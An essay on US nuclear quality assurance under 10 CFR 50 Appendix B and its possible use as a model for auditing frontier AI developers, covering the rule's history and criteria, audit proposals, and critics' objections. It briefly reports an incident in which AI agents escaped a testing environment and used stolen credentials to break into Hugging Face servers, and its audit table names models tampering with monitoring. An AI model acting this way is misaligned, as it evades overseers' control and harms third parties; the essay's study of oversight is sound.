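# Nuclear quality assurance (10 CFR 50 Appendix B) as a model for AI assurance

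## What the nuclear rule requires

Nuclear quality assurance (QA) is the planned, documented work a company does to gain confidence that the equipment its plant relies on for safety will do its job. In the United States, it is governed by Appendix B to Title 10, Part 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which lists eighteen criteria in a few pages. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) adopted the rule in June 1970, and the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), enforces it today. Companies usually comply by following NQA-1, a much longer standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence have looked to nuclear practice for ideas, and Appendix B is a natural place to look because most of its text concerns how an organization works, with very little about reactors.

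### Why the Atomic Energy Commission wrote it

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, by the 1960s plants were growing more complex and the consequences of failure more severe, and incidents and near misses pointed to a need for formal programs to prevent errors in design, fabrication and construction.

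CER Corporation's *History of 10CFR50, Appendix B, and Its Impact on Nuclear Power Plant* (1993), for which Marc Meyer interviewed several of the people involved, gives a longer history of the rule. In October 1966, an unauthorized design change at the Fermi 1 plant in Michigan led to a partial meltdown of the core. A few weeks later, the AEC issued a report on ten small demonstration reactors. The most perplexing problem in the report was that standard catalogue equipment did not meet its specifications. Heat exchangers, for example, arrived with defective welds, leaking tubes and dirt inside. In 1967, the AEC learned of bad fuel-assembly welds at Oyster Creek and Big Rock Point.

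The push for written criteria came from the licensing boards that held hearings on construction permits, which asked the AEC for them in September 1967. A year later, at a hearing on Commonwealth Edison's Zion plant in Illinois, board members John Buck and Steward Forbes learned that the AEC staff had accepted the utility's QA program without having any criteria for it. Buck had just visited another of the company's sites, where the forms for a reactor building's foundation had given way and wet concrete had poured over the workmen. He asked how Zion's procedures would have dealt with that. The utility doubted that they would have covered it, because it believed the accident could not weaken the building. Forbes then asked who decided what was important. He learned that this was decided through a mix of formal and informal practice that the AEC had never evaluated, and he called it a "trust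 me" type of program.

Commonwealth Edison told the board that criteria might help but could not replace the regulator's judgment of an applicant's experience, competence and management. It added that rushing to write them might displace that judgment.

The AEC wrote fifteen criteria for Zion and sent a team to test the utility against them in December 1968. The team found seven in effective use and expected six more to be ready in time. The other two, design review and corrective action, were unsatisfactory. The utility promised to fix both and received its permit before the end of the year. AEC staff kept arguing over whether such criteria should be guidance or law until Harold Price, the director of regulation, decided on law.

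The Atomic Energy Commission's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR Part 50* (1969) credited its requirements to the agency's experience with its own reactors and with industry, and to the QA programs of the Defense Department and NASA. CER Corporation estimates that roughly 38 percent of the requirements came from an internal AEC standard for test reactors, 29 percent from the military specification MIL-Q-9858A, and 8 percent each from a NASA standard and ASME's code for reactor vessels. More than a third of the requirements therefore came from military and space contracting, which is some evidence that rules of this kind can move between industries.

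### Whom it binds and what it covers

The current rule applies to applicants for permission to build or operate a nuclear power plant or fuel reprocessing plant, and to applicants for approval of a site, a design or a manufacturing operation (CustomsMobile, *Appendix B to Part 50*, with amendments up to March 2026). It still applies to them once they hold the license. An applicant may delegate the QA work to contractors but remains responsible for it.

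The rule covers equipment, usually called "safety-related", that prevents or limits the consequences of postulated accidents that could cause undue risk to the public. This includes a pump that cools the core after a pipe breaks, but not a pump in the staff canteen. The rule applies to every activity that could affect the equipment's safety function, including design, purchasing, shipping, storage, cleaning, installation, testing, operation, repair and modification.

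Appendix B defines quality assurance as the "planned and systematic actions necessary to provide adequate confidence" that an item will perform satisfactorily in service. Quality control is the part of quality assurance that deals with an item's physical characteristics. The rule requires only "adequate confidence" and does not attach a probability to it.

### The eighteen criteria

**Organization and program (I and II).** Criterion I distinguishes achieving quality from checking that others have achieved it. The company must set out in writing who has the authority and duty to do each. The people who check must be free to identify problems, propose or start solutions, and verify that the solutions have been carried out. They must report to a level of management high enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations." Companies can choose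 their own organizational structure, but whoever is responsible for QA at a given location must have direct access to the levels of management needed to do the job. QA staff still work for the company they check, and the reporting line protects their independence. Even this arrangement was new to some utilities, since Commonwealth Edison had no QA department when its Zion hearing opened.

Criterion II requires the company to start a written quality assurance program as early as practicable and maintain it for the life of the plant. The company must list the items the program covers, train the people whose work affects quality, and regularly review whether the program is adequate. It must also match its control over each item to that item's importance to safety, which is the basis of what the industry calls the graded approach.

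**Design, procurement and documents (III to VII).** Criterion III, design control, requires the company to translate the design basis correctly into specifications, drawings, procedures and instructions. The design basis consists of the functions an item must perform and the values that bound its design. Someone other than the original designer, who may work for the same organization, must then check the design by reviewing it, calculating the answer another way or running tests. Where a test is the only check on a particular feature, the company must test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. Later changes, including those made in the field, need the same degree of control as the original design, and normally the approval of the organization that produced it. Fermi 1 had shown the harm an unauthorized change could do. According to CER Corporation, design control was among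 the parts of the draft that most worried the industry's advisers, who had no existing industry standard to compare it with.

The next four criteria are meant to keep purchasing and construction consistent with the design. Purchase documents must include the technical requirements and, where necessary, oblige the supplier to run its own QA program (IV). Workers must follow written instructions or drawings that contain numerical or descriptive acceptance criteria (V). Authorized people must approve those documents and each change to them, and the approved version must be in use where the work happens (VI). The buyer must evaluate suppliers, inspect at the factory or on delivery as appropriate, and have documentary evidence of conformity at the plant before anyone installs or uses the item (VII).

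**Items, special processes, inspection and tests (VIII to XIV).** Every part must have an identifier that links it to its records, such as a serial number or the heat number of a batch of steel (VIII). Criterion IX covers special processes, including welding, heat treating and nondestructive testing, whose results can't readily be judged by inspecting the finished product. A weld can look sound but be brittle inside, and cutting it open to check destroys it. The company therefore qualifies both the procedure and the person in advance, and makes sure that the qualified person uses the qualified procedure. Criterion X applies the same reasoning to any work where inspecting the product is impossible or disadvantageous. The company must then monitor the methods, equipment and personnel instead. If neither inspection nor monitoring is adequate alone, it must do both.

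Under Criterion X, inspectors may not inspect their own work. The company can set hold points, where work stops until a designated representative consents. Criterion XI requires written test procedures with acceptance limits taken from the design documents, and XII requires calibrated instruments. Handling, storage and shipping must not damage the item (XIII). Tags, stamps or similar marks must show which inspections the item has passed and whether it is in operation, so that nobody accidentally skips a test or opens the wrong valve (XIV).

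**Nonconformance and corrective action (XV and XVI).** A nonconformance is a failure of an item or its documents to meet a stated requirement. Criterion XV requires the company to identify and document the item, separate it from good stock where appropriate, notify the affected organizations, and then accept, reject, repair or rework it under a written procedure. The company may legally accept a nonconforming item, but the rule forbids using one inadvertently.

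Criterion XVI requires two levels of corrective action. The company must promptly find and correct every condition adverse to quality, such as a failure, a deficiency or defective equipment. If the condition is significant, the company must also determine the cause, act to prevent a repetition, and report the condition, cause and corrective action to the appropriate managers. Appendix B does not define "significant," so which problems get these extra steps depends largely on how the company classifies them. The rule's principal author, Bill Morrison, and his supervisor, Bob Minogue, told Meyer that a QA program could only be as effective as its procedures for nonconformance and corrective action. Industry advisers had objected that the draft's requirements in this area went beyond current practice, but Morrison and Minogue did not want to compromise.

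**Records and audits (XVII and XVIII).** Inspection and test records must identify the inspector, the type of observation, the result, whether it was acceptable, and the action taken on any deficiency. The company must also keep retrievable records of the qualifications of personnel, procedures and equipment.

Criterion XVIII, the last, requires audits of the whole quality assurance program, both to verify compliance and to determine whether the program is effective. A company could do the first well and the second badly. The company must plan the audits, repeat them periodically, and use trained people who have no direct responsibility for the area they audit. Managers of that area review the results, and auditors return to deficient areas where necessary.

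### From the regulation to the shop floor

Appendix B gives few numbers. It requires "periodic" audits without specifying how often, and "sufficient" records without specifying how many. Guidance, an industry standard and each company's own program supply the details.

The guidance began with the Atomic Energy Commission's *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Design and Construction)* (1972), which described one acceptable way to comply. The current version is Regulatory Guide 1.28, Revision 6, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Quality Assurance Program Criteria (Design and Construction)* (2023). A regulatory guide is not binding, and a company may use another method if it can justify it. In Revision 6, the NRC endorses the 2017, 2019 and 2022 editions of NQA-1, with exceptions, and supplies some of the missing intervals. A company should audit the applicable parts of its own program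 at least once a year, or once during an activity that lasts less than a year. It should audit a supplier every three years and evaluate it every year in between, although simple standard items that the buyer can check on delivery may need no supplier audit. Several buyers can share one audit, but each remains responsible for the audit's adequacy. Companies must keep some records for as long as the item is in the plant or in storage for future use.

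NQA-1 first appeared in 1979. The 2022 edition, ASME's *Quality Assurance Requirements for Nuclear Facility Applications*, has four parts. Part I contains eighteen requirements, numbered to match the eighteen criteria in Appendix B. Part II adds requirements for particular kinds of work, including cleaning, concrete construction, computer software and the purchase of commercial items. Parts III and IV are guidance. A company chooses the portions that apply to it and makes them binding through its contracts and procedures.

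The level below the standard is the company's own program. The applicant describes it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and explains how it will satisfy Appendix B. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Reports Concerning the Revised Basis for QA Programs* lists programs the agency has approved, including those of Westinghouse, NuScale and Kairos Power. Rules also limit how the company can change the program after approval. The NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* lists separate provisions on changing the description and on reducing the commitments in it.

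Buyers then audit suppliers, and the NRC inspects. For the first plant of a new design, NRC inspectors visit vendors to confirm that the detailed design and the finished equipment match what the applicant promised. A proposed alternative to Appendix B, called Appendix T, could end some of that oversight for later copies of the plant. The NRC accepts an ASME certificate as evidence that a supplier has a suitable documented program, but Regulatory Guide 1.28 leaves the buyer responsible for making sure that the supplier follows that program.

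Many useful parts come from factories without a nuclear QA program, and commercial-grade dedication is the process for accepting them for safety-related use. The buyer, or a supplier acting as the dedicating company, identifies the characteristics that a part's safety function depends on, which NQA-1 calls critical characteristics. It then verifies them, for example by testing the part or surveying the factory's controls. Dedication must provide reasonable assurance that the part will perform its safety function, and is itself subject to Appendix B. For calibration and testing laboratories, the NRC also accepts recognized international accreditation in place of the buyer's survey, subject to conditions.

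### One pump, from requirement to audit

A hypothetical pump shows how the criteria work together. A plant's accident analysis assumes that after a large pipe break, the pump will send 200 liters of water a second to the core, starting within 30 seconds of a signal. An engineer turns this into a specification for flow, pressure, starting time and earthquake resistance. A second engineer, who had no part in the design, checks the specification by another method (Criterion III).

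The buyer's purchase order includes the specification and a clause requiring the manufacturer to run a QA program (Criterion IV). The buyer also confirms that it has audited the manufacturer within the last three years (Criterion VII). The manufacturer needs a relay that it can only get from an ordinary electrical catalogue, so it dedicates one. Its engineers choose switching time and tolerance of heat and vibration as the critical characteristics, and test samples from the batch.

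In the workshop, a welder joins a carbon-steel nozzle to the pump casing. The records give the steel's heat number (VIII). The welder is qualified for this procedure (IX) and has the current instruction at the bench (V, VI). Work stops at a hold point until the buyer's inspector has looked at the joint (X). A radiograph shows nothing wrong. On the test stand, the pump delivers 207 liters a second through a calibrated flow meter (XI, XII), and the inspector hangs a tag on the pump to show it passed (XIV). The pump travels to the plant in a sealed crate (XIII).

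A receiving inspector finds a hairline crack beside a weld on a pump. She tags the pump, has it moved to a locked area and writes a nonconformance report (Criterion XV). The engineers decide to have the pump repaired, so the manufacturer cuts out the weld, remakes it, and repeats the radiograph and the flow test.

Because the utility classes the crack as significant, somebody also has to find the cause (XVI). A heater in the manufacturer's storeroom had failed, and the welding electrodes had absorbed moisture. Hydrogen from damp electrodes can crack steel days after a weld has cooled, which explains why the first radiograph showed no crack. The manufacturer traces the same box of electrodes to eleven other welds, warns the customers who have them, and begins a daily temperature log for the storeroom. Under a separate rule, Part 21, the companies must also consider whether they have to report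 the defect to the NRC.

Eight months later, an audit team picks the pump's serial number from a list. It pulls the weld record, the welder's qualification, the radiographs, the flow meter's calibration certificate and the nonconformance report (XVII, XVIII), and finds them complete. The auditors then ask for the storeroom's temperature log and find four weeks blank, a gap that inspecting the pump would not have revealed. They write a finding, the manufacturer's managers have to answer it, and the team comes back to check.

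### What the rule leaves to others

The figure of 200 liters a second stayed the same throughout this process. QA gave the utility grounds for confidence that the pump would deliver it. The accident analysis addresses whether that flow is enough to keep the core cool. The NRC's licensing review and other rules, such as the general design criteria in Appendix A to Part 50, address whether the analysis covers a severe enough accident.

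The distinction is not absolute, because Criterion III also applies design control to accident analyses. An independent checker should therefore catch an arithmetic mistake or a wrong input in the calculation behind the 200 liters. But the checker works from the accidents and safety limits in the plant's license, so a plant with faultless records can still have a flood wall that is too low if its design basis assumed too small a flood.

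The regime also depends on written requirements. Design control translates them into specifications and drawings, tests take their acceptance limits from them, and a nonconformance is by definition a departure from them. Without a stated requirement, an inspector can still notice something odd about an item but cannot record what it should have been.

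## The case for requiring the same of AI developers

An auditor at a pump factory can ask for a weld record and expect to get it, but few outsiders can do the equivalent at a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators get no more access than ordinary customers. Developers that grant more access usually do so through confidential contracts, and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Advocates of stricter assurance start from the problem that outsiders have no good way to check a developer's claim that its model is safe or that it followed its own safety policy. Publishing everything would be a poor remedy, because some details would help attackers or competitors.

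The advocates also doubt that harder testing of finished models would close the gap. A test lasting a few weeks may miss an ability that appears only under skilled prompting, and a later change to the software around the model can make the result out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) adds that results also become outdated as people find new ways around a model's refusals, and that controls on a model's behavior do not stop a thief from copying it. Some harm could also come before there is a product to test. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that a developer may use a powerful model internally for a long time, or that somebody may steal it during development. Criterion X of Appendix B similarly requires a company to monitor the process when inspecting the product is impossible or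 disadvantageous.

The rest of the argument is a comparison with other hazardous industries, where companies must document how they work and let outsiders check. Brundage and colleagues cite the Chernobyl accident, which the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed on the reactor's design, human errors and violations of operating rules. Examining the hardware alone would have missed the errors and violations.

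The strength of this comparison depends on how closely AI development resembles those industries. Kierans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rismani and colleagues, who found that hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices uncovered hazards in machine-learning projects, but needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. Kierans and colleagues also concede that AI, unlike aircraft software, may gain abilities its makers did not foresee.

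### Documents that a court could use

Kierans and colleagues want developers to document their safety measures throughout development, including any unexpected abilities they discover during training, and expect much of the pressure to do so to come from liability law. Their main precedent is a 1932 American case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver lost its cargo. Most other tugs had no working receiver either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could hold a developer to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), even if its rivals ignore it. NIST suggests, for example, that developers have a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues think many developers have no such plan and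 may already be in breach, but they cite no case in which a court has applied this reasoning to AI.

Kierans and colleagues draw on research about Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident, which described a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. They also draw on findings that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how they govern themselves beyond the regulatory minimum, and that good documentation can reduce an operator's liability. They would therefore revise NIST's framework so that companies record how they dealt with safety problems, which risks they traded off and why, and whose expertise they drew on. They mention neither Appendix B nor NQA-1.

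Finally, they borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. They propose that a federal body certify AI developers with good safety practices, and that certified developers get a similar cap. The history supports this proposal less than they suggest. Congress capped nuclear liability thirteen years before the Atomic Energy Commission adopted Appendix B, and in 1968 Commonwealth Edison still had no QA department. Utilities built QA programs because the regulator made them a condition of the license.

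### Who should check, and how deeply

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk. The company may have good controls on its public chatbot but not on an internal research model with wider permissions. Someone may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still do harm once other software chains its actions together. A company may also guard its public service but keep the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, on a poorly protected server. The auditors would therefore examine models, computing hardware and how the company makes decisions.

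Audits differ in how much they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they do | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, through queries; its written reasoning; company statements about training | Run their own tests for dangerous abilities; interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
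| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internal data from key systems; sample logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents | Repeat a sample of the company's tests; compare release decisions with policy | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Monitor models and computing use automatically; review major decisions as they happen | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
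| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; training data; physical facilities | Inspect without warning; test hardware for tampering; use several independent teams | New evasion techniques; hardware compromised before delivery |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they counted a few recent assessments as AAL-1 and considered AAL-4 infeasible. They draw on nuclear power for hazard analysis, monitoring over a system's whole life, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, but they don't mention Appendix B or NQA-1 in that discussion. An Appendix B audit would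 probably be closest to AAL-2, because the auditors sample records, compare them with practice and mostly assume that nobody is forging them.

Brundage and colleagues consider a company's own audit department too close to the company to give credible assurance by itself, but Gomez and colleagues see more use for it. Internal audit is already standard in banks and listed companies, where it examines the company's controls and reports to the board. At an AI developer, internal auditors could check whether tests of a model measure what they should, whether systems such as access controls and monitoring work, or whether the right people approve releases. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of models as the most direct, but also the most expensive and the quickest to become outdated. They rate audits of governance as the least expensive and the longest to stay valid. Major models come out about every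 110 days, so an annual audit could span three releases.

They see advantages in a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and controls who sees the most sensitive material. Their ratings are judgments based on professional auditing standards and AI governance research, and they do not list Appendix B or NQA-1 as a basis for them. Nuclear practice uses checkers both inside and outside the company.

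In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law under which the government would do the checking. It covers developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework and name an officer responsible for it. A regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks, and later revisions could not reduce the margin of safety. Senior officials could order an immediate halt to dangerous work, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court.

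Government examiners would ask whether a developer follows its framework, which ARI calls compliance assurance, and whether the framework meets the federal minimum, which it calls adequacy assurance. Private verifiers could gradually take over most compliance work, but the government would never delegate adequacy assurance. At first the government would examine alone. Later each developer would also choose an accredited verifier for each type of risk. Eventually the government would assign a second verifier in place of its own examiners, though it would still do a share of the examinations itself. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, to make the verifiers less dependent on the companies they examine.

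ARI models all this on the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks, the board that oversees company auditors, and the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It names neither Appendix B nor NQA-1. Adequacy assurance also covers more than a nuclear QA audit, which does not assess whether a plant's safety limits are strict enough. The NRC assesses that in its licensing review.

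### What developers have put in writing

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks since a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, and then two more reviewed all 780 scores. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

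The median company scored 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of the best-scoring commitments would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the ceiling was 75 percent and the median 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic committed to roughly annual outside reviews, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes."

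The study did not score a nuclear operator on the same criteria, so its scores are easier to use for comparing AI companies with each other than with nuclear ones. The ceiling also depends partly on G42, which received top marks on several governance criteria. SaferAI, the organization behind the study, had helped write G42's framework. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the study had scored, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.

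A larger limitation is that scoring documents cannot show what companies do. A careless developer that makes many promises can score higher than a careful one that publishes little. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share such results. They also did not judge the quality of promised processes, so a company could earn credit for a danger threshold set far too high. They conclude that outsiders need independent audits to tell these cases apart.

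European law goes further for some AI products. Article 17 of the European Union's AI Act requires a written quality management system whose contents resemble those of an Appendix B program. The system must cover "design, design control and design verification", testing before, during and after development, data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers and staff. But Article 17 has no counterpart to Criterion I's requirement of independence from cost and schedule. For most of the uses it covers, the company verifies that its own system complies, whereas the NRC reviews a nuclear applicant's program.

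Article 17 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, a category based mainly on use, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. Training a frontier model does not make a company subject to Article 17. The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

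Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. The code requires them to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage large-scale risks and to report the results to the board. Gomez and colleagues note that developers following the code may decide for themselves whether to bring in an outside assessor.

### A contaminated safety test

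None of these proposals works through Appendix B criterion by criterion. The following example is invented to show what that might involve.

In a hypothetical case, a developer will release a model only if it refuses at least 99 percent of 1,000 dangerous test requests. The model refuses 992 and goes on sale. Six weeks later, an engineer searching the training data for something else finds 800 of the requests there, each followed by an example refusal. The model had refused all 800 of those in the test, but only 192 of the 200 it had never seen, or 96 percent, which is below the developer's threshold.

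Criterion III would have required the developer to state the test's purpose, which was to show that the model refuses dangerous requests that are new to it. A checker who had not designed the test should then have asked how the developer knew the requests were new. A contractor wrote the refusals used as training examples, so Criterion VII also applies. The developer should have evaluated the contractor and, before using each delivery, obtained evidence that it was acceptable, such as a search for text matching the developer's safety tests. Criterion XI requires a test procedure to ensure that the necessary conditions are met before the test begins. If one of those conditions had been that the search found no matches, the developer could not have counted 99.2 percent as a pass.

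After the engineer reports the problem, Criterion XV applies. The developer must document the problem, set the batch aside so that no other team trains on it, and tell the businesses that built products on the model. The developer must also decide whether to withdraw the model, repair it or accept it as it is. A released model is harder to set aside than a defective pump, and if the developer has published the weights, it cannot recover the copies.

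Using an invalid test to sell a model is surely a significant problem, so Criterion XVI requires the developer to find the cause. The developer learns that its testing team had emailed the contractor the whole test as a sample of the requests it wanted. Deleting the batch would not stop this from happening again, so the developer moves its tests to a store that contractors and the data team cannot open. It then looks for other models trained on the contractor's work and finds two.

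Six months later, auditors from outside both teams pick a recent release and ask for the search records (XVIII). The records are complete and show that the staff followed the procedure, but the procedure is inadequate because the search looks only for exact wording and would miss a translated or reworded copy of the test.

### Freedom to report a problem

The engineer in this example reports what she found, and her managers act on it, even though the product is already on sale and fixing it will cost money. Criterion I exists because managers do not always act on such reports. Boeing employees checked parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the aviation regulator before the aircraft's two fatal crashes. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

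A dispute at OpenAI shows how little outsiders can establish when a company and its safety staff disagree. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. It brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. In October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

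OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave no further details. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals may have discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

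Under Criterion I, OpenAI would have had to set out its safety staff's authority and duties in writing beforehand. Such a document should settle whether Korbak's dealings with METR were part of his job. The criterion would not show which account is right, however, and it does not stop a company from firing QA staff who mishandle information.

A separate NRC rule also forbids nuclear employers from punishing workers for raising safety concerns and allows the agency to fine companies that break it. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework included a whistleblower policy but no commitment against retaliation. A nuclear company could still defend a dismissal, but it would have to show investigators with access to the evidence that it had a legitimate reason. In OpenAI's case, the public has the company's statement and the researchers' letter and posts.

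## The objection that process rules cost much and do not ensure quality

Independent checkers, search records and written duties all take time and money. Some critics with long experience of the nuclear industry argue that QA programs are expensive and do little to improve what gets built, because they check paperwork and procedures instead of products. If these critics are right, copying Appendix B would burden AI developers without making their models much safer.

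### Testing the weld or the welder

Jack Devanney, the principal engineer of the ThorCon molten salt reactor, is one of the bluntest critics of process rules. He previously designed oil tankers and naval ships. According to Energy Central's *What is the point of nuclear innovation?*, the difference in cost between the two convinced him that the US Navy's approach to QA, which resembles the nuclear one, is wildly inefficient. Crawford's (2021) review of Devanney's book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* gives his remedy as "test the weld, not the welder." Devanney argues that Korean shipyards build better ships on time and for less money because they inspect the work itself and guarantee that it will meet a strict specification.

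Devanney, in *The N-stamp*, applies the argument to the newer reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, whose design relied on large steel modules that Shaw Industries made in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Shaw held three of the ASME certificates known as N-stamps, which attest that a supplier has an adequate QA program, but not that anyone has inspected a particular product. Devanney writes that Westinghouse, which was responsible for the modules, trusted the certificates and checked Shaw's QA reports in Pittsburgh. The utilities deferred to Westinghouse, partly because their lawyers feared that interfering would lead to claims. When the modules arrived, they were so far out of specification that they did not fit into the building and had to be scrapped or extensively reworked.

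The NRC inspected the Lake Charles plant at least twice, so Devanney overstates the case by saying there were no outside inspectors there. Inspectors arrived unannounced in September 2012 and stayed five days, and the agency issued a notice of nonconformance (NRC 2012). The NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report of Chicago Bridge & Iron Lake Charles* (2015) records another five-day inspection, after the plant had changed owners, and another notice. But a five-day visit is a poor substitute for having someone there while the work is going on, and Devanney's main complaint, that the buyers had nobody at the plant, is still valid.

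Appendix B did not require the buyers to work this way, and a supplier's certificate does not relieve a buyer of responsibility. But Criterion VII calls for inspection only "as appropriate", which lets a buyer inspect very little, and a certificate makes that easier to justify.

The shipbuilding system that Devanney prefers also includes more process than his slogan suggests. A ship's insurers require a classification society, an independent inspection service that repeats most of the main design calculations, approves every drawing and witnesses every test. It charges about 2 percent of the ship's price. The owner sends inspectors too. The shipyard, the classification society and the owner each have a team at the main engine's factory that can reject the engine. Much of this work would fit under Appendix B's criteria for design control and inspection. The larger difference is what the checkers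 stand to lose. The insurers pay if the ship sinks, the owner's crew has to sail it, and the yard pays a penalty if it is late.

Some properties are also hard to test in a finished product. Engineers cannot subject a completed reactor building to the earthquake it is designed to survive, so they test materials and parts and calculate the rest. An epoxy anchor can hold in a short pull test and still creep out of its hole over several years. In that case, the record of which epoxy the workers used is more informative than the test. But testing welders can fail too. The trade magazine ENR reported that workers at Lake Charles conspired in 2010 to cheat on a welder qualification test. Shaw itself reported the violation to the NRC.

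### What the programs cost suppliers

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Utilization of ISO 9001 and Other Non-nuclear Suppliers for Safety-related Applications* (2025) describes a shortage of suppliers qualified to NQA-1. The institute, the industry's trade association, attributes the shortage to plant closures early this century and the expense of maintaining NQA-1 programs in what looked like a shrinking market. Demand is now rising, but established industrial suppliers are reluctant to run a nuclear QA program alongside the one they already have. The institute gives no figure for the cost of a program and does not estimate how much of the shortage falling orders would have caused on their own.

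Its solution is to let a buyer start from ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management. The buyer would compare the supplier's existing program with the relevant parts of Appendix B, add requirements where the program falls short, and control the purchase under the buyer's own nuclear program. Makers of medical devices, trains and oil equipment already use standards that add to ISO 9001 in this way. NRC staff and the industry's research institute concluded in 2003 that ISO 9001 could meet Appendix B with supplements.

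Following the procedures also costs money. Hartz, a former insider, told ENR about welds at Lake Charles that were longer than the drawing required, for example 14 inches instead of 12. A Westinghouse employee on site could have accepted such a weld immediately. Instead, staff wrote a nonconformance report, which went from Lake Charles to Pittsburgh, then to Charlotte and back before anyone could remove the red tag. Hartz said each change took months. Appendix B requires someone to document a nonconformance and decide what to do about it, but it does not require that person to work off site.

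Richter (2026) argues in *A 21st Century Nuclear Industry Needs a 21st Century Quality Approach*, a presentation for the Nuclear Energy Institute, that Appendix B puts "paperwork over performance" and can make equipment less safe. Because few suppliers have NQA-1 programs, buyers turn to commercial-grade dedication of ordinary parts. Richter cites a 2025 NRC notice of repeated failures in dedication, in which buyers had missed critical characteristics, lacked documents, or failed to control digital devices embedded in the parts.

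This is hard to reconcile with Devanney's slogan. Dedication often means testing a finished part whose manufacture the buyer did not control, which is close to testing the weld. Richter blames the failures on parts built to unknown requirements and wants suppliers to know the nuclear requirements before they start. Both men think the present system produces too much paperwork. But Devanney wants more inspection of products, while Richter complains of "inspection over prevention" and wants better management of the work.

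### Quality failures under the rule

In the early 1980s, Congress asked the NRC why several plants under construction had serious quality problems even though Appendix B applied to them. In a 1984 NRC staff report, *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (NUREG-1055), Altman, Ankrum and Brach compared four troubled projects (Marble Hill, South Texas, Zimmer and Diablo Canyon) with three that had avoided major problems. They concluded that the root cause was that utility management could not or did not control the whole project. Several utilities had built coal or gas plants successfully but underestimated how different a nuclear plant would be.

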